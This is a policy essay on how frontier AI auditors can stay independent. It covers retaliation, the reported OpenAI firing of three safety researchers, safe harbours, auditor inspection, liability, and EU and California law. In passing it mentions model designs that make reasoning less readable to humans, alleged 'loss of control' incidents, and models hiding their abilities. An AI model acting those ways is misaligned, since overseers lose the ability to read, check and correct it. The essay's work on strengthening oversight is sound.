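An AI evaluator can owe a developer much more secrecy on one job than on another. If Goodfire finds a fault in a training run while working for OpenAI's researchers, it need only tell them, unless the fault puts people outside the company in serious danger. If METR found a similar fault while assessing the risks of that run for the public, telling only OpenAI would not be enough.

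Some engagements serve both the developer and the public. A test before a model's release can help the developer fix problems and help customers decide whether to use the model. The developer can reasonably hear the results first and have a short time to act on them. But its interest in private advice shouldn't override customers' interest in knowing the auditor's conclusion. Similarly, a patient with a contagious disease is entitled to treatment but can't require the doctor to keep the disease from the health authority.

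The developer and the evaluator need to agree before the work begins whether it is an independent audit or confidential advice. Otherwise the developer can wait for the results, then call the work an audit if they are good and advice if they are bad. Staff might also speak frankly because they think the work is advice, and later learn that it was an audit.

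## Protection from retaliation, professional bodies and law

A developer that has agreed to good terms may later want to punish an auditor for a harsh report, and an auditor that expects this may soften its report. Contracts, reputation, professional discipline and law can each make both less tempting, but all four are limited in frontier AI so far.

### How a developer can punish an auditor

A developer can most easily punish an auditor by not inviting it back, which breaks no contract and requires no explanation. Transluce starts its six weeks at OpenAI in early December. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will probably be writing its first report while negotiating its second engagement. The negotiations may well have no effect on the report, but readers can't check that.

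*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Hardly any specialist can meet the requirement of operational independence, because every voluntary auditor depends on the developer for access.

A developer can retaliate against an auditor it pays by ending the payments. Whether or not it pays the auditor, it can sue for breach of a confidentiality clause, and even a failed suit can harm the auditor because of the cost of defending it. A hypothetical $2 million defence would equal about 15% of the contributions METR received in 2024, and a smaller group might not survive the expense.

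Finally, a developer can intimidate its own employees instead of the auditor. The auditor may never notice, because it can't tell an employee who has nothing to report from one who is afraid to talk.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood staff who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. All three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for humans to read.

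Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, describes what led to the dismissals. On 1 September, a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their Signal messages to disappear. Balesni says the security staff suspected Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, of passing on the information. Greenblatt denies it. About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

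The three researchers each describe a different reason for their firing. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies. Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports her account that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove that access, and that she told the executive about the mistake within minutes.

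OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking out. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach went beyond what they had described in public. OpenAI also told NPR that they had broken its rules more than once and that the problem wasn't confined to their work with an outside group, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

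#### Weighing the two accounts

By late November, neither side had published evidence that settles the matter, and no independent investigator appears to have reported on it. California sued OpenAI that month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, who accused the company of some 80 "loss of control" incidents and of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The lawsuit may reveal internal documents, but an accusation about OpenAI's culture doesn't show why it fired these three people.

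Understanding AI points out that OpenAI would have strong reasons to deny retaliation if it had retaliated, so employees can learn little from its denial. The researchers' denials are also weak evidence, since a person who had leaked secrets would be unlikely to admit it. Both accounts could be partly right. Korbak doesn't dispute that he used Signal, and OpenAI could have enforced a real rule more harshly against someone it found troublesome.

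OpenAI's silence about the details is the weakest part of its case. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a good reason not to publish its evidence, but not to deny the three researchers a written explanation, which they say they never received. The researchers' case also has a weakness, because the messages that disappeared might have cleared Korbak. He calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and many people in Silicon Valley would agree.

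In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. They mostly judged OpenAI by its past conduct because they had little other evidence.

The dismissals damage future audits regardless of who is right. As an invented example, suppose ten employees know about a serious problem and each independently has a 20% chance of telling an auditor. The chance that at least one does is 89%. If the dismissals cut each person's chance to 5%, the chance that the auditor hears from anyone falls to 40%. If only three people know, it falls from 49% to 14%. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang had the same worry about what employees would tell auditors, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

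One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but in November it signed a new agreement with METR. Mother Jones noticed a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Balesni recalls watching from the inside as auditors negotiated for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and he says nobody had a good answer.

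#### Rules for employees

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this by telling employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture. Employees therefore know they may discuss a worrying test result with METR if it falls outside those categories.

OpenAI's terms with Apollo put more of the burden on the employee. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff OpenAI hasn't approved, so those employees can't complain to Apollo about management without management finding out. OpenAI lets assessors ask to speak to more people, as Boise State Public Radio reported, but asking would show the company whom they want to hear from.

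A better rule would let staff share anything with auditors that is not on a written list of exceptions, and would provide an approved channel whose records neither side can delete. If the developer wanted to discipline someone for talking to an auditor, it would have to give written reasons to that person and to a reviewer outside management. The developer could still fire people for leaking its secrets, but it would find it harder to fire staff on a pretext, and the remaining staff could tell which had happened.

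### Contracts and safe harbours

An auditor can best reduce its exposure to retaliation by agreeing a narrow confidentiality clause before it starts work, because a developer can threaten to sue only over what the clause covers. The clause should list the kinds of information that are secret and leave the auditor free to warn public authorities of serious danger. Broad terms can silence people even if nobody enforces them. Until 2024, OpenAI had exit agreements under which former employees who criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists published them.

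Committed funding protects an auditor from a developer or donor angered by one report. The commitment has to be binding for longer than the engagement, so that nobody can withdraw the money after reading the draft. A reserve covering a year's running costs would give much the same protection.

The developer can also promise not to sue over good-faith work, as the AI Evaluator Forum asks in its open letter. A written promise protects the auditor better than goodwill because the auditor can show it to a court. Transluce's published terms for its OpenAI pilot don't include such a promise, but they do set out a route for disputes. These go first to OpenAI's point of contact, and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce will report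 what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to obstruct the audit unnoticed, though the committee is part of the organisation that Transluce is examining.

No contract protects people who test a model without one. A university researcher who probes a chatbot for dangerous answers may be breaking the terms of service, and the company can close the account or threaten legal action. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). It has two parts:

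- A legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing weaknesses.
- A technical safe harbour, which protects such researchers from losing their accounts. An independent body could approve them in advance, or they could appeal to one after a suspension.

The two parts deal with different threats, lawsuits and account suspensions. Few companies would sue a university over a paper about their chatbot, but a company can easily suspend a researcher's account, which can end a project in a day.

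Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models after release and publish the results. The promise covers only evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service, misusing customers' data or using their findings to make threats.

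Conditions like those in the Code largely address critics' worry that attackers would claim to be researchers, since anyone who steals customer data loses the protection whatever their motive. A company's promise binds only that company. If a test breaks into someone else's systems, as happened in Irregular's tests, their owner can still sue.

### What a profession would add

An auditor's reputation is supposed to keep it honest even without supervision. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), an American appeals court rejected a fraud claim against an accounting firm partly because the judges couldn't see why the firm would risk its reputation for two years' fees.

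Reputation is a weaker safeguard for new auditors, who have little of it to lose. Suppose a developer hints that a gentle report will lead to another contract worth $1 million, and there is a 20% chance that someone later exposes the auditor for softening its findings. An established auditor with $20 million of future work at stake has an expected loss of $4 million, so it should refuse. A new auditor with $2 million at stake has an expected loss of $400,000, so a purely self-interested one would agree. In this example, reputation protects readers only if the auditor's future work is worth more than $5 million.

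Most people who start AI safety non-profits could earn more elsewhere, so a calculation based purely on self-interest describes them poorly. It also leaves out who will provide their future work. If that work comes mainly from developers, a reputation for leniency might bring in more of it.

A strong reputation isn't enough to keep an auditor independent. Arthur Andersen had one when it audited Enron, and the firm had far more to lose than it could earn from one client. But the partners who handled Enron stood to gain personally by keeping its executives happy.

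Professions penalise individual members for misconduct. A doctor whom the regulator strikes off can't practise at another hospital, but no formal rule stops an AI evaluator who knowingly hides a finding from taking a job at another evaluation organisation.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examined whether AI assurance should become a profession in *Going pro?* (2025). The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which practitioners founded in 2023, is trying to establish such a profession. Professions usually have a code of conduct, a way of deciding who is qualified and a procedure for removing people who break the code. The code is the easiest of these to write, but it has the least effect on its own.

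Accreditation is more developed for organisations than for individuals. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, sets requirements for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. A certifier can meet it without being able to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, so this accreditation is not evidence of skill in testing frontier models.

Discipline is the hardest part in a small field, because a panel of evaluators would often be judging a friend or a rival.

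#### An inspector of auditors

American accountancy had the same problem on a larger scale. In 2002, after Enron's collapse, Congress transferred most of the supervision of public companies' auditors from the profession to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, sets standards, and can fine or bar firms and individuals. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. It keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

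Some evidence suggests that inspection works. For years, several countries refused to let the board's inspectors visit local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared those firms with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries that refused differ from the others in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it fits the results of the Gujarat experiment.

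Inspections of AI auditors could start small, with a few security-cleared inspectors re-examining one or two of each auditor's engagements a year. They would read all the evidence, including anything redacted from the auditor's report. This would give readers of a report like METR's November assessment the second opinion they lack. It would also protect auditors, because an inspector's finding that the work was sound would counter a developer's accusation of incompetence.

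The main drawback of inspection is that some auditors would leave the field. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small American audit firms stopped auditing public companies between 2001 and 2008, a period that includes the creation of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The firms that left tended to be the worse ones, so investors may have benefited. AI auditing is too small a field to lose more than a few firms, so inspectors should begin by giving advice and move to penalties as the field grows.

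#### Should people be able to sue the auditor?

Lawyers call auditors gatekeepers when others depend on their approval. Gatekeeper liability makes auditors pay if they approve something they shouldn't have, so new auditors would risk losing money as well as their reputation.

An auditor's liability for negligence can far exceed its fee. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for ordinary negligence, though the firm could still be liable for fraud. The court reasoned that a careless audit could otherwise make the firm liable to an unlimited number of strangers. AI makes the imbalance worse. If an auditor charged $600,000 for a basic audit and faced a 0.1% chance of paying $1 billion in damages, its expected liability would be $1 million, more than the whole fee. Most auditors would leave the market, and the rest would write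 reports with too many qualifications to be useful.

Liability for knowing or reckless falsehoods has neither problem, because an honest auditor can avoid it. Liability for ordinary carelessness should probably be capped at an amount that insurance can cover.

Approval can also be too valuable to the developer. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers that passed review by a certified private body a legal defence in some injury lawsuits. This would have encouraged developers to seek audits, but also to choose the most lenient certified auditor. A law that offers such a defence needs a strict inspector to oversee the auditors.

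### What the law requires

The EU has the strongest legal powers over access. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A company that refuses them access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Private evaluators depend for access on the Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

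California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, instead relies on companies to publish information and on staff to report dangers.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets in | The Commission and its experts, by law; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Nobody, but large developers must publish how far they used outside evaluators |
| Independence | The AI Office is still working out its criteria | Not defined |
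| Access | Programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code | Left to contracts |
| Confidentiality | Officials and appointed experts must protect trade secrets | Developers may redact for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| Publication | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to manage risks | Safety frameworks and model reports, with the type of each redaction and the reason for it |
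| Retaliation | Companies that sign the Code promise none against good-faith evaluators | Protects safety staff who report serious dangers to officials or to certain people inside the company |

SB 53 protects employees who manage serious risks if they warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with power to investigate. Outside auditors aren't on that list. Someone in Korbak's position might be protected for warning his manager about a catastrophic risk, but not for telling METR the same thing. Adding auditors the company has admitted would close this gap without letting staff talk to anyone they like.

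California's two September 2026 laws on auditors, SB 813 (the standards) and AB 1405 (the registry), could together begin a system of accreditation. They will do little to protect auditors from retaliation if a developer can punish a registered auditor by switching to another.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still only a proposal, so no auditor can rely on it yet.

#### The White House Accord

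The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

Companies can plausibly claim to comply with the Accord while giving auditors different levels of access. Anthropic cited the Accord when it gave METR's team access close to an employee's. According to ITPro, OpenAI also cited it for its four pilots, although Transluce says its own access there isn't comparable to an employee's. A reader who hears that a developer complies with the Accord therefore learns only that some outside auditor has some access.

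The Accord may still be useful, though its effect on the quality of audits is probably small. A company that has promised the president an auditor would be embarrassed to have none, and the signatories can't easily object in principle to a law that requires what they have already pledged.

### Can enforcement wait?

The public has already learned new things from voluntary audits. Under a private agreement, METR published its finding that Anthropic's risk report understated the pace of AI research, and Anthropic continued to work with METR. Developers and auditors also expect to deal with each other again, and both care about their reputations. Legal enforcement therefore isn't part of the minimum, at least for now.

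However, publicity works only against breaches that outsiders can see. If a developer blocks a conclusion, the auditor can say so publicly. If the developer doesn't renew an engagement, outsiders will notice but won't know why. If it makes clear to its staff that talking to auditors will hurt their careers, outsiders may see nothing at all, so this kind of breach most needs a law or a strong contract.

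Publicity is also weakest when the finding matters most. If good relations with auditors are worth $50 million to a developer over the next five years, it will tolerate a mildly embarrassing report to keep them. But if the developer is worth $500 billion and a report would cut that by 1%, suppressing the report saves it $5 billion, 100 times what it loses by breaking its word. A company about to sell shares, or one that has just found a dangerous flaw in its best model, could easily be in that position.

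OpenAI's November programme is a mild example. Outsiders noticed at once that it fell short of Altman's promise, but the company went ahead anyway and lost some credibility. A company with more to hide would have reason to accept a greater loss.

Repeated dealings and publicity can support audits for a few years, while most findings are embarrassing but not ruinous, but they are a poor reason to trust an audit when a developer has the most to hide. Until a law protects employees who talk to auditors, an auditor should ask for that protection in its contract. If the developer refuses, the auditor can still report what it found in the records, but it shouldn't treat the staff's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.
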